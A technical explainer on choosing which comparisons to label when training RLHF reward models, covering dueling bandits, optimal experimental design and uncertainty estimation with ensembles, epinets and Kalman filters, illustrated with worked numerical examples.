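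Double Thompson sampling does not require a Condorcet winner. Wu and Liu proved a regret bound of O(K² log T) for any matrix in which no pair is split exactly 50–50, measuring regret by how many rivals an option beats. When a Condorcet winner exists and the matrix lacks certain ties, the bound improves to O(K log T + K² log log T). They also ran simulations on two sets of five rankers from a Microsoft dataset. In the set with a Condorcet winner, the algorithm had much lower regret than earlier methods, including RUCB. In the other set, a variant that breaks ties by estimated regret had less than a tenth of the regret of CCB, an algorithm that uses upper confidence bounds to find Copeland winners. Double Thompson sampling also performed well when answers arrived late, as they do when a team buys labels in weekly batches. Google DeepMind later combined the algorithm with neural networks.

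### Low regret is not the same as finding the winner

Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that regret depends on which options an algorithm compares, while sample complexity counts every comparison equally. Regret is a reasonable measure for a search engine because users see every comparison. A paid rater charges the same to compare two terrible responses as two excellent ones, so sample complexity suits that setting better.

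The two aims can lead to very different choices. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues consider a tournament that promotes the winners of small groups. Suppose one group contains three bad options, and the better of any two wins only 51% of the time. Finding the best of the three takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 comparisons. If the best option overall would beat all three almost every time, each of these comparisons adds nearly the maximum regret of ½. Their own algorithm, Interleaved Filter, compares one current favourite with all the remaining options in turn and drops any that clearly lose to it, so it never has to establish which of the bad options is best.

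A full ranking does require that information. Busa-Fekete and colleagues study the Mallows model, in which people's rankings scatter around one central ranking. With K options, their bound for recovering the whole ranking is roughly log₂ K times their bound for finding the top option, or about ten times for 1,000 options. A simple method for ranking under the Bradley–Terry model runs Quicksort repeatedly, with raters making the comparisons, then ignores the sorted lists and fits scores to all the answers. As it runs, Quicksort increasingly compares options of similar rank, which random pairing seldom does.

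Comparing the best option with itself incurs no regret but provides no information. Algorithms that minimize regret can therefore collect poor training data for a reward model. Regret still matters when the raters are users of a live product.

### When the prompt changes every time

RUCB and double Thompson sampling need many comparisons of the same few options. In RLHF each prompt has its own possible responses, and a developer may never use the same prompt twice. A contextual dueling bandit treats the prompt as the context and its responses as the arms, and the learner has to apply what it learns from one prompt to others. Researchers therefore usually describe each prompt and response by a list of d numbers, called features, and assume that the score depends on them in some regular way. In the linear case, the score is a weighted sum of the features, so every label helps to estimate the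 same d weights instead of a separate matrix for each prompt.

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, let the learner choose the prompt as well as the responses. They extend the idea of a Borda winner by defining a response's contextual Borda value as its chance of beating a response drawn uniformly at random for the same prompt. This gives each response a number of its own, so confidence bounds work much as they did for captions. Their algorithm, AE-Borda, works as follows:

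1. Fit a smooth function to the labels so far, giving an estimate and upper and lower bounds for the Borda value of every response to every prompt.
2. For each prompt, subtract the highest lower bound from the highest upper bound. Choose the prompt with the largest difference.
3. For that prompt, choose the response with the highest upper bound and compare it with a random response.
4. When the labels run out, answer each prompt with the response that had the highest lower bound at any point.

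Suppose the highest upper and lower bounds on the answers' values are 0.90 and 0.85 for a recipe prompt, and 0.80 and 0.45 for a tax question. AE-Borda requests the next label for the tax question because the value of its best available answer is much less certain.

The guarantee bounds the gap in score between the best response and the chosen one on the worst prompt. With high probability, after T labels, this gap is at most of order 1/√T multiplied by a term that measures how complicated the score function can be.

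The guarantee depends on three assumptions. Raters' choices must follow differences in score, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The score and the Borda value must both be smooth functions of the features, with a known limit on how sharply they vary. A difference in score must produce a difference of similar size in the Borda value. For linear functions, the complexity term is of order d log T, which is manageable. For the flexible functions that a squared-exponential kernel allows, it is of order (log T)^(d+1). With ten features and 10,000 labels, this is about 4 × 10¹⁰, so the bound is far too large to be useful even after dividing by √10,000.

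The method fails for language models because a random opponent, drawn uniformly from all possible strings, would be gibberish, and any readable answer would beat it. Nearly all plausible responses would then have a Borda value close to 1, making them hard to tell apart. Mehta and colleagues therefore dropped the random opponent when they adapted the method to language models.

### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

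In the setting that Ji, He and Gu (2024) analyse in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, prompts arrive at random and the learner decides whether each comparison is worth a label. They assume linear scores and known features. Their algorithm is called APPO, for active proximal policy optimization, after a common method of updating a language model in small steps. For each prompt it does the following:

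1. Estimate the d weights from the labels so far.
2. Draw one response at random as a reference.
3. Compute an optimistic estimate of how far every other response's score exceeds the reference's, and select the response with the highest.
4. Calculate how uncertain the difference between these two responses is. If the uncertainty is at or below a threshold Γ, show the pair without asking for a label and leave the model unchanged.
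5. Otherwise, draw the first response from the current policy instead, ask a rater to compare it with the reference, and make the policy more likely to give responses with high optimistic estimates.

The uncertainty in the fourth step is √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z), where z lists the feature differences between the two responses and the matrix Σ is the sum of zzᵀ over all the pairs that raters have labelled, plus a small starting value. If n labelled pairs all differed in the same way as the new pair, the new pair's uncertainty is about 1/√n. If the new pair differs in a feature that was the same within every labelled pair, its uncertainty remains high however many labels the developer has bought.

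Leaving out constants and logarithms, the uncertainty in one direction falls to Γ after about 1/Γ² labels, so d independent directions require d/Γ². Ji and colleagues set Γ to about Δ/√d, where Δ is the smallest amount by which an inferior response ever falls short of the best one. This gives the bound on labels, which is of order d²/Δ². The confidence interval for a difference in score is about √d times as wide as the uncertainty, so when APPO does not ask for a label, the possible error is smaller than Δ. The response that appears to be the best must then be the best, and these rounds add no regret. Over N labelled rounds, regret is of order d√N, and replacing N with d²/Δ² gives the regret bound, d²/Δ.

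Neither bound grows with the number of prompts. If Γ is zero, APPO collects a label every time and its regret bound is d√T, which keeps growing with T. With ten features and a Δ of 0.1, a gap at which raters pick the better response 52.5% of the time, the formulas give 10,000 labels and a regret of 1,000. Halving Δ quadruples the labels and doubles the regret. The number of possible responses, which is extremely large for language models, does not affect these orders of magnitude, but it does increase the regret bound of an earlier algorithm by Sekhari and colleagues.

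The theory is weakest in its dependence on Δ, the smallest gap across every prompt and every inferior response. Two answers that differ by one comma may have almost identical scores, which makes Δ close to zero and both bounds enormous. The right threshold Γ also depends on Δ, which nobody knows in advance, so in practice a developer has to tune Γ. High-dimensional features also make the bounds large, since d² is nearly 17 million for a model that represents text with 4,096 numbers. Ji and colleagues count regret only for the first response, because they reason that a user offered several responses will take the best one. The random reference response therefore adds no regret.

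### Adding scores, and protecting users

A developer can ask raters for scores as well as comparisons. *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that chooses between the two kinds of question at each step. A score gives information about how good one option is and a comparison about the difference between two, but both depend on the same hidden weights, so the algorithm combines all the answers into one confidence region for those weights. It then divides its questions among single options and pairs to distinguish the best option from the others as quickly as possible. In the paper's experiments, this took fewer questions than using either kind alone.

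A second version accounts for the cost of each kind of question, which could matter a great deal when experts write long evaluations but make comparisons quickly. The guarantees on the number of questions and total cost hold in the limit as the permitted probability of error approaches zero. They also assume that raters apply the same standard when scoring a response as when comparing it with another.

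Exploration on live users raises a different problem, because the most informative pair may be two bad answers. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, require a learner to stay close to the quality of an existing system while it explores. They measure each answer by its chance of beating the best one available, which is at most 50%. If the existing system's answers have a 40% chance and the learner may fall short of that by 5% of its value, the better answers in the learner's pairs must average at least 38% throughout the run.

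The algorithm for linear scores, MaxInP-BC, tracks how far it has provably exceeded the minimum. It first proposes the most uncertain pair among the responses that could still be the best. If showing that pair might make it fall below the minimum, it instead pairs the existing system's response with an informative alternative. Comparing the existing response with itself would be equally safe, but the answer would be random and the learner would stop improving. This caution adds a term to the regret bound that does not grow with the number of rounds.

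Deb and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds on 50 artificial problems, allowing quality to fall at most 5% below the existing system's. The unconstrained version of the algorithm fell to 84% of the existing system's quality and stayed below the 95% limit for roughly the first 100 rounds. MaxInP-BC never fell below 99%, but its total regret was 1.39 times that of the unconstrained version. Always showing the existing system's response was also safe, but had 3.5 times the regret of MaxInP-BC. Deb and colleagues tuned the confidence bounds to widths their proofs don't cover, so their theorem doesn't guarantee the safety they observed.

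## How are comparisons chosen when almost every prompt is new?

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used Anthropic dataset as 161,000 questions with two answers each. Counting wins for each pair of answers, as RUCB does, would give only one vote per question. The learner therefore has to use features to share information between prompts, as APPO does.

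Developers usually take the features from a language model, as the numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. Liu, Shi and Sun list 768 of them for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for Mistral 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. In the linear reward model, if z lists the feature differences between responses A and B, and w lists the weights, then

P(A beats B) = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d) = σ(wᵀz).

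Suppose there are only two features, detail and warmth (real features have no such names). A rater compares two equally warm recipes and prefers the more detailed one. That label raises the weight on detail, which also changes the prediction for two answers to a tax question if one is more detailed. It doesn't change the prediction for a pair that differs only in warmth. The problem is to choose comparisons that together determine all the weights.

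### How much information one comparison carries

Fisher information measures how precisely a set of labels determines the weights. For one comparison it is p(1 − p)zzᵀ, where p is the chance that A wins and zzᵀ is the d-by-d matrix with zᵢzⱼ in row i and column j. The information from separate labels adds up to the information matrix M. With many labels, the estimated weights have a covariance of about M⁻¹, so the standard error of a pair's score gap is about √(zᵀM⁻¹z). APPO uses the same formula but leaves the factor p(1 − p) out of M.

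That factor is the variance of the answer. It is 0.25 when raters split evenly and 0.0475 when they split 95 to 5, so a 95-to-5 pair needs about five labels to provide as much information as one label on an even pair with the same feature differences. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares this to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how strong either player is.

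An even split can be uninformative too, if the responses are nearly the same. With a single feature of weight 1, responses that differ by 0.2 on that feature split raters 55 to 45 and give only 0.01 units of information. A difference of 2.4 gives 0.44 units even though 92% of raters would agree, which is one reason to label some lopsided pairs. At a difference of 6, the information falls to 0.09 units.

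### D-optimal and G-optimal design

With several features, a selection rule has to reduce the matrix M to a single number that it can maximize or minimize. Suppose the labels so far give an M with 10 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The standard error is then 0.32 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The developer can buy a comparison between two responses that differ by 2 in only the first feature or only the second. If raters would split evenly on both comparisons, either label adds 0.25 × 2² = 1 to the diagonal entry for its feature.

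D-optimal design maximizes the determinant, which for a diagonal matrix is the product of the diagonal entries. The first comparison would raise the determinant from 10 to 11 and the second would raise it to 20, so the rule chooses the second. The plausible values of the two weights form an ellipse whose area is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant. The first comparison would shrink this area by 5% and the second by 29%.

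G-optimal design minimizes the largest variance among the predictions of interest. Here the estimated score gap has a variance of 0.4 for the pair that differs in the first feature and 4 for the pair that differs in the second. A label on the second pair halves the larger variance to 2, while a label on the first leaves it at 4. Both criteria therefore choose the second pair. They agree because a new label multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)zᵀM⁻¹z, where zᵀM⁻¹z is the variance of the pair's estimated score gap. If p(1 − p) is the same for every pair, labeling the pair with the most uncertain score gap increases the determinant most.

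A 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz extends the connection to a whole budget. If the designer fixes each pair's share of the labels in advance and ignores p(1 − p), the shares that are best for D-optimality are also best for G-optimality. After n labels, the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z is then d/n. An optimal design also needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different comparisons, however many prompts there are. That is 666 for 36 features, but 8.4 million for 4,096.

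### Avoiding near-duplicates in a batch

When a developer buys labels in batches, ranking candidate pairs by their individual scores can fill a batch with near-duplicates, because similar pairs get similar scores. Scoring the whole batch by its determinant accounts for this overlap.

Suppose M starts as diag(1, 1) and the batch has room for two comparisons. Candidates 1 and 2 are almost identical, and each would add 1 to the first diagonal entry. Candidate 3 would add 0.8 to the second. Alone, candidate 1 or 2 would raise the determinant to 2 and candidate 3 would raise it to only 1.8, so choosing the top two by individual score would select candidates 1 and 2. But together those two give a determinant of 3 × 1 = 3, while candidates 1 and 3 give 2 × 1.8 = 3.6.

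Maximizing the determinant still allows repeated comparisons where they help. Starting from diag(10, 1), two comparisons along the second axis give a determinant of 10 × 3 = 30, while one along each axis gives 11 × 2 = 22. The rule keeps selecting the second axis until its entry catches up with the first. This repetition is useful because a single noisy answer provides very little information.

### Why random prompts can waste labels

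Most projects draw their prompts at random. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which random sampling fails. The two responses differ by (1, 0) on all but one of N prompts, and by (−0.5, 0.87) on the remaining prompt. The true weights are (0.5α, 0.87α), where α is large, so the better response leads by α/2 on every prompt.

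With 10,000 prompts and 100 random labels, there is at least a 98% chance that the unusual prompt never comes up and that every label favours the better response. The best-fitting weights of length α are then (α, 0). These weights rank the responses correctly on the 9,999 ordinary prompts, but on the unusual one they score the worse response α/2 higher. The example is extreme, since it requires raters who agree 99.99% of the time. Das and colleagues also judge a method by its worst prompt. The loss averaged over all 10,000 prompts would be negligible, so the example matters only to a developer who cares about rare prompts.

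Active Preference Optimization (APO) searches every prompt and every pair of its responses for the pair whose score gap is most uncertain, requests a label for that pair, refits the weights and repeats the search. In the example, it would reach the unusual prompt by the second label. Unlike AE-Borda, it uses uncertainty to choose both responses. After T labels, its loss on the worst prompt is at most of order d√(κ/T), where κ is 1/[p(1 − p)] for the most lopsided pair that the model allows. κ is about 21 if that pair is split 95 to 5, and about 1,000 if it is split 99.9 to 0.1. The 2025 version of *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* adds a proof that no method can beat order d/√T when the responses form a d-dimensional hypercube. APO matches this bound except for a logarithmic factor and the dependence on κ.

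Das and colleagues first tested APO on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to simulate a rater who prefers positive text. A reward model trained on 250 pairs chosen by APO (5% of the 5,000 available) was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random pairs (40%). They then trained GPT-2 with each kind of reward model. The version based on 10% of the pairs, chosen by APO, beat the version based on a random 40% in about 60% of comparisons.

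APO also won 60% to 40% on Anthropic's dialogue data, with 2,000 labels for each method and a reward model as the judge. That result is weaker evidence for typical projects, because Das and colleagues built the training pool to make careful selection important. Of its 8,000 pairs, 4,500 had nearly equal scores and only 1,000 were among the clearest cases. Unlike the version in the theorem, the APO used in these experiments leaves out p(1 − p) and takes the most uncertain pairs in each batch without updating M between picks, so it can choose near-duplicates.

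### Planning every label in advance

Mukherjee and colleagues choose all the questions before raters answer any. Each question comes with K answers, and the rater ranks them all. They assume the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining answer. Each question then contributes the feature differences of all its pairs of answers. Their algorithm, Dope, computes what share of the labels each question should get to maximize the determinant, and draws questions in those proportions. Since p is unknown before any labels arrive, Dope leaves out p(1 − p), which weakens the guarantee by a constant factor.

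With d features, n labels and lists of fixed length, the largest squared prediction error is of order d²/n. Uniform sampling can do much worse if one feature matters in only one of L questions, because that question gets n/L labels on average. The bound for uniform sampling is of order dL/n, which is about 56 times as large with 36 features and 2,000 questions.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope on 2,000 questions with five answers each from Nectar, a dataset of ranked chatbot answers. Dope ranked the answers as accurately with 150 labelled lists as APO, the next best method, did with 500. On 2,000 questions from the Anthropic dataset, Dope needed 300 labels to match what APO and uniform sampling achieved with 1,000, so APO had little or no advantage over uniform sampling on this task. The researchers also tested a more adaptive version of Dope and found no measurable benefit with two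 answers per question.

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, apply the same idea to individual pairs. Their method computes a nearly optimal design over all available pairs, collects all the labels in one batch and fits the weights once. The method is judged only on the responses chosen at the end, so it may select a pair that includes a worse response over a pair of excellent responses with similar features.

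They prove that the error on the worst prompt is of order d/√T, up to logarithms, and that no method can do better than this order. Here d is the number of features and T is the number of labels. With 16 features and a million labels, the upper bound on the expected error is about 1.95, barely below the limit of 2 that their assumptions already impose, and the lower bound is about 0.00003. The theorem shows how the error shrinks as labels are added, but the bounds are too far apart for a developer to work out how many labels to buy.

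Planning in advance also requires a known pool of prompts. If prompts arrive one at a time and the learner must pick a pair from each, Scheid and colleagues show that some sequences of prompts make every method fail. They suggest working in batches as a compromise, using the answers to previous batches to plan the next.

### Updating the design as the reward model learns

Shen and colleagues follow this batch approach with a neural reward model. They use the outputs of its last hidden layer as features, estimate p for each candidate pair with the current model, and choose a batch that makes the determinant of the Fisher information large. After raters label the batch, they retrain the whole network and recompute the features.

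Each round started from 500 random prompts with ten stored responses each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs. The method drew 20,000 of these as candidates. Checking every possible batch was infeasible, so as an approximation it calculated how much the determinant for the entire pool would fall if one pair counted slightly less, and took the pairs with the largest effect. A pair with many near-copies in the pool has little effect on its own, so the method favours unusual pairs. However, it could still pick two pairs that were nearly identical to each other if both differed from the rest of the pool.

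They compared eight selection methods on responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and batches of 125 to 1,000 labels. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of human raters. The tests measured how well each new reward model ranked 500 responses to a prompt, and how good its top-ranked response was. D-optimal design gave the best and most stable results, both in its basic form and in a version that also counts the information from earlier batches. The alternatives included choosing comparisons with predicted probabilities nearest to 50%, choosing those with the largest predicted score gaps, and maximizing the determinant without the p(1 − p) factor.

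Smaller batches improved D-optimal design, and with 10,000 labels retraining took only a few minutes. Comparing responses to different prompts also helped every method in most cases. A simulated rater can make these comparisons easily because a reward model gives every response its own score. They are much stranger for a person, who might have to decide whether a recipe is better than an explanation of income tax.

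### When a wide interval no longer matters

D-optimal and G-optimal design reduce uncertainty wherever it is large. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels if the aim is to predict which response raters prefer. The predicted winner depends only on whether the score gap wᵀz is positive or negative. If the interval for this gap lies entirely above zero, the winner is already clear even when the interval is wide, whereas a narrower interval that contains zero leaves the winner uncertain.

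| Pair | Estimated score gap | Half-width of interval | Half-width minus size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

Selecting the widest interval would give pair A, although its winner is already clear because the whole interval, from 0.5 to 2.5, is above zero. Uncertainty sampling, an older method, selects the pair whose estimated gap is closest to zero, which here is pair C. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule selects pair B, using the last column, which shows how far each interval would have to shrink to exclude zero.

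To find the best possible allocation, they first imagine that the true weights are known. The model gets a pair right if its error is smaller than the pair's true gap, and the error is roughly proportional to √(zᵀM⁻¹z). The ideal design therefore makes the largest value of

√(zᵀM⁻¹z) / |wᵀz|

as small as possible. G-optimal design has the same numerator but no denominator. Dividing by the gap means that a pair with a gap of 0.1 needs a standard error ten times smaller than a pair with a gap of 1.

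The true weights are unknown in practice, so their main algorithm approximates this design in rounds:

1. Buy a warm-up sample using G-optimal design and fit the weights.
2. Use these weights to plan labels that will estimate every unresolved gap to within ε, which starts at 1. The plan can include resolved pairs if their labels help with the others.
3. Buy the labels, refit the weights and drop every pair whose estimated gap is larger than ε in either direction.
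4. Halve ε and return to step 2 until no pairs remain.
5. Buy new labels for all the comparisons from the rounds and fit the final model to these alone.

The last step roughly doubles the cost of the rounds. Zhao and Jun need the step because their confidence bound doesn't hold when the choice of comparisons depends on earlier answers.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the final model correctly predicts the preferred response for every pair in the pool. The leading term in the number of labels is ρ*, the square of the ratio above under the ideal design, times logarithmic factors. Unlike the d/√T guarantees, this term depends on how difficult the pool is. The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of labels for any method with the same guarantee. If no true preference is more lopsided than 95 to 5, ρ* is at most 2.6 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound. If preferences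 can be as lopsided as 99.9 to 0.1, it is at most 125 times that quantity.

The guarantee has other terms, which can be far larger. For a pool of 100 pairs with 15 features, score gaps of at most 1 and 95% confidence, the warm-up sample alone would need more than six million labels under the formula. Zhao and Jun used 75 warm-up labels when they tested a practical version on such a pool. That version resolved more pairs than five alternatives at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, the latter an average of 200 per pair. Uncertainty sampling did much worse because it concentrated on the hard pairs, which all shared one direction, and neglected the other directions.

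The greedy rule needs no warm-up formula, but its theoretical support is limited to a special case. Suppose each of d pairs has its own feature, and every gap is 1 except one, which is ε. A G-optimal method then needs about d/ε² labels, while the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The greedy rule saves labels because only the pair with the small gap needs many of them, just as only the close rivals needed many ratings in the caption contest.

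Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on preferences recorded by Anthropic's raters. They kept a Gemma 2 language model fixed, trained only a linear layer on its features, and requested 50 labels at a time. Over 50 random splits of the data, the layer consistently predicted held-out preferences more accurately with the greedy rule than with random selection, uncertainty sampling, APO, D-optimal design or a threshold rule for examples that arrive in sequence. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up. D-optimal design did well early and then levelled off, which Zhao and Jun attribute to its making no use of the answers, although their formula for it does estimate p(1 − p) from them.

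They then used the trained models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two other reward models gave higher average scores to the greedy rule's picks than to those of any alternative. The advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

The smaller benefit in this second test points to a weakness in the objective, which counts every wrong prediction equally. A pair that raters split 51 to 49 needs about 500 times as many labels as one with a reward gap of 1, yet choosing the wrong response would hardly matter to a user. If raters split exactly evenly, no number of labels would resolve the pair, and the theory assumes such ties don't occur. Zhao and Jun defend the objective because they think a reward model should rank all responses correctly, not only find the best one. They leave open how much a more accurate reward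 model improves the language model trained with it.

### If the features or the link function are wrong

All these calculations assume that the features capture everything raters care about and that the logistic function correctly links score gaps to choices. If two answers differ only in one wrong digit and their features are nearly identical, z is close to zero. The calculated uncertainty about the pair is then also close to zero, so a rule based on it will not select the pair for labeling, even though the label would expose the mistake.

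A wrong link function causes a different problem, because the fitted weights then depend on which comparisons the rule selects. Suppose one answer in five is a random click, so even the best response wins only 90% of the time. Suppose also that two features each have a true weight of 1. If the rule measures the first with pairs that differ by 1 and the second with pairs that differ by 4, the estimates would approach 0.78 and 0.51 as labels accumulate. A response with 1.3 units more of the second feature and 1 unit less of the first is better by 0.3, but the fitted model scores it 0.11 lower. Further labels only narrow the intervals around the wrong values. Random selection still leaves an error, but it fits the model to the usual mix of pairs instead of the unusual ones that a design tends to favour.

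The experiments test these assumptions to different degrees. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a linear model to each dataset and drew their simulated answers from it, so both assumptions held exactly and their threefold savings are probably optimistic. Zhao and Jun's test on human answers is more demanding because people's answers need not follow a logistic formula, but it does not measure how much either assumption hurt the results. Their theory also covers other link functions, but the learner must be given the correct one.

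Zhao and Jun kept the language model fixed so that their theory would apply. Developers usually train the entire reward model, which changes the features as well as the weights. Shen and colleagues recompute the features after each round, but the Fisher matrix still covers only the last layer and leaves out uncertainty in the layers beneath it. Liu, Shi and Sun note that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are for deep reward models. One way to include uncertainty in the other layers is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree.

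## How can a reward model tell what it does not yet know?

Researchers used disagreement between reward models to choose comparisons before they applied RLHF to chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip showed better behaviour. They trained three reward models on the answers, each on its own random resample. To choose the next questions, they drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, had all three models predict the preferred clip in each pair, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

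With 700 human labels per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels each. Training on human labels there often worked only as well as training on 40% fewer labels from a simulated rater. The researchers also taught a robot to do backflips, which had no reward formula, using 900 answers collected in less than an hour.

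These successes don't show that choosing the clips helped. To test that, Christiano and colleagues compared their disagreement rule with random selection. In place of human labels, they used a simulated rater that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. They called the rule "a crude approximation" and reported that it made performance worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022) say in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that it improved label efficiency in about three quarters of the tasks. Each result averages only three to five runs.

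### Why one probability is not enough

A single reward model can give the same 50% preference probability to a pair that splits raters evenly and to a pair for which it has no relevant training data. Training doesn't separate the two cases, because 50% is the best prediction for the next label in both.

Several reward models together can distinguish the two cases. In this example, three models predict whether response A will beat response B in each of two pairs.

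| | Pair 1: score gap | Pair 1: chance A wins | Pair 2: score gap | Pair 2: chance A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model 3 | −1.4 | 0.20 | −0.1 | 0.48 |
| Average | | 0.50 | | 0.50 |
| Variance | | 0.06 | | 0.0004 |

For pair 1, the predictions differ from their average by 0.30, 0 and −0.30. The squares of these differences are 0.09, 0 and 0.09, and their average is the variance, 0.06. (Some researchers divide the sum by one less than the number of models, which gives 0.09 but ranks the pairs in the same order.) The disagreement rule selects pair 1, while a rule based on the average prediction scores the pairs equally.

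The variance also has an exact place in the total uncertainty about the next answer. If p is one model's prediction and p̄ is the average, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

Both pairs have a total of 0.25. The first term estimates the noise among raters, and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty. For pair 1 the terms are 0.19 and 0.06, while for pair 2 nearly all of the total is in the first term. The accuracy of this split depends on the set of models, since models that all make the same mistake will show no variance.

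The variance should be calculated from the predicted preferences, not from the separate scores. Suppose three models score A and B at 1.0 and 0.2, 3.0 and 2.2, and 5.0 and 4.2. All three predict that A wins 69% of the time, but each response's score has a standard deviation of 2. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, builds an interval for each score and then combines the extremes. If the intervals extend one standard deviation either way, A's chance of winning could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of a score, so this apparent uncertainty is meaningless. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* limit the problem with a training penalty that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair near zero.

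### Keeping the models different

Training several complete language models as reward models takes a lot of compute. An ensemble needs less compute if it uses one language model with frozen weights and trains several small networks, called heads, on the features from that model's last layer. The language model then runs once for each response, however many heads there are.

The heads must agree where the labels determine the answer and disagree elsewhere, but different random starting weights do not always ensure this. In the simplified reward model with two features, detail and warmth, imagine that no labelled pair differs in warmth. Three heads start with warmth weights of −0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. The labels have no effect on these weights, but the usual penalty on large weights pulls all three towards zero. The heads would then agree that warmth has no effect, although the labels contain no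 evidence about it.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) instead penalizes the distance from each head's starting weights. In the example, the warmth weights would stay at −0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, and the heads would disagree about any pair that differed in warmth until labels on such pairs pulled the weights together.

Randomized prior networks achieve the same thing by making each member of an ensemble the sum of two networks, one random and fixed, the other trained. On labelled examples, the trained network learns to compensate for the random one, so every member's output is close to the labels. Far from those examples, the trained network has not learned to compensate, and the random networks keep the members' outputs apart. The size of the random networks' output determines how much uncertainty the ensemble starts with.

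An epistemic neural network produces many such reward models from a single network. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, add a second input, the index z, which the developer draws at random. Each value of z gives a complete set of scores, so 100 values give 100 plausible reward models. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which z is the number of one of its members. Their own design, the epinet, adds a small network to an existing one:

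score = base network(x) + trainable part(features of x, z) + fixed random part(x, z).

Here x is the prompt and response, and the model is trained to fit the labels under many values of z. After training, the score should vary little with z on familiar examples and more on unfamiliar ones. Only the small network has to run again for each new z. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues proved that a version trained on slightly perturbed labels approaches the exact Bayesian answer as the dimension of z grows. Dwaracherla and colleagues added an epistemic neural network on top of Google's Gemini Nano and reported large savings in simulated labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also bases its selection rules on an epistemic neural network.

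### Dropout, Laplace approximation and Kalman filtering

Dropout randomly switches off part of a network at each training step. If the developer leaves it on when making predictions, repeated passes give different answers, and their spread serves as an uncertainty estimate. This requires only one trained network. However, the spread depends on the dropout rate as well as on the data. With a fixed dropout rate, some spread remains no matter how many labels the network has learned from, so it is a doubtful measure of epistemic uncertainty.

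The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It measures curvature, which is how sharply the fit to the labels worsens as the weights move away from their best values. High curvature means that the labels determine the weights well. The method models the plausible weights as a Gaussian centred on the best values, with the inverse of the curvature as its covariance. For a linear reward model, the curvature is the Fisher information plus a term for the prior. Full curvature matrices are too large for language models, so developers usually apply the method only to the last layer or to small trainable additions called adapters.

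A Kalman filter keeps a running average and covariance for the weights and updates both after each label, without retraining on the earlier ones. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use an extended Kalman filter, which replaces the curved logistic function with a straight line at the current estimate. They call their method PreferenceEKF. With a single weight, which currently has mean m and variance v, the update is as follows:

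1. Predict p, the chance that A wins, using m.
2. Compute the slope h, which is how fast p changes as the weight changes. In the linear case it is p(1 − p) times the feature difference.
3. Compute the gain k = vh / (vh² + noise), where the noise setting is the assumed variance of a label.
4. Change the mean to m + k(label − p), with the label equal to 1 if A won and 0 if B won, and the variance to v − khv.

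Suppose the model's estimate of a feature's weight has mean m = 0 and variance v = 1, and response A scores 2 higher than response B on that feature. The predicted probability p that a person prefers A is then 0.5, and the slope h of that probability with respect to the weight is also 0.5. With Zhou and Biyik's noise setting of 0.07, the Kalman gain k is 1.56. A label for A raises the mean to 0.78 and cuts the variance to 0.22.

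A noise setting of 0.07 suits raters who rarely make mistakes. If raters split evenly on the pair, the label's variance is 0.25, and a filter set to that value would only reduce the weight's variance to 0.5. Using 0.07 for these raters would shrink the weight's variance too quickly. Zhou and Biyik found that performance was sensitive to the noise settings, and that a low setting combined with a wide starting distribution caused overfitting after a few labels.

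The covariance matrix is the main obstacle in a large network. With 5,000 weights, it has 25 million entries. Zhou and Biyik track only 200 combinations of weights, so their matrix has 40,000 entries. They find these combinations by training the network briefly on eight labelled pairs, saving 200 snapshots of its weights along the way, and extracting the main directions in which the weights moved. Randomly chosen directions worked about as well when there were enough of them.

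### Checking the estimates

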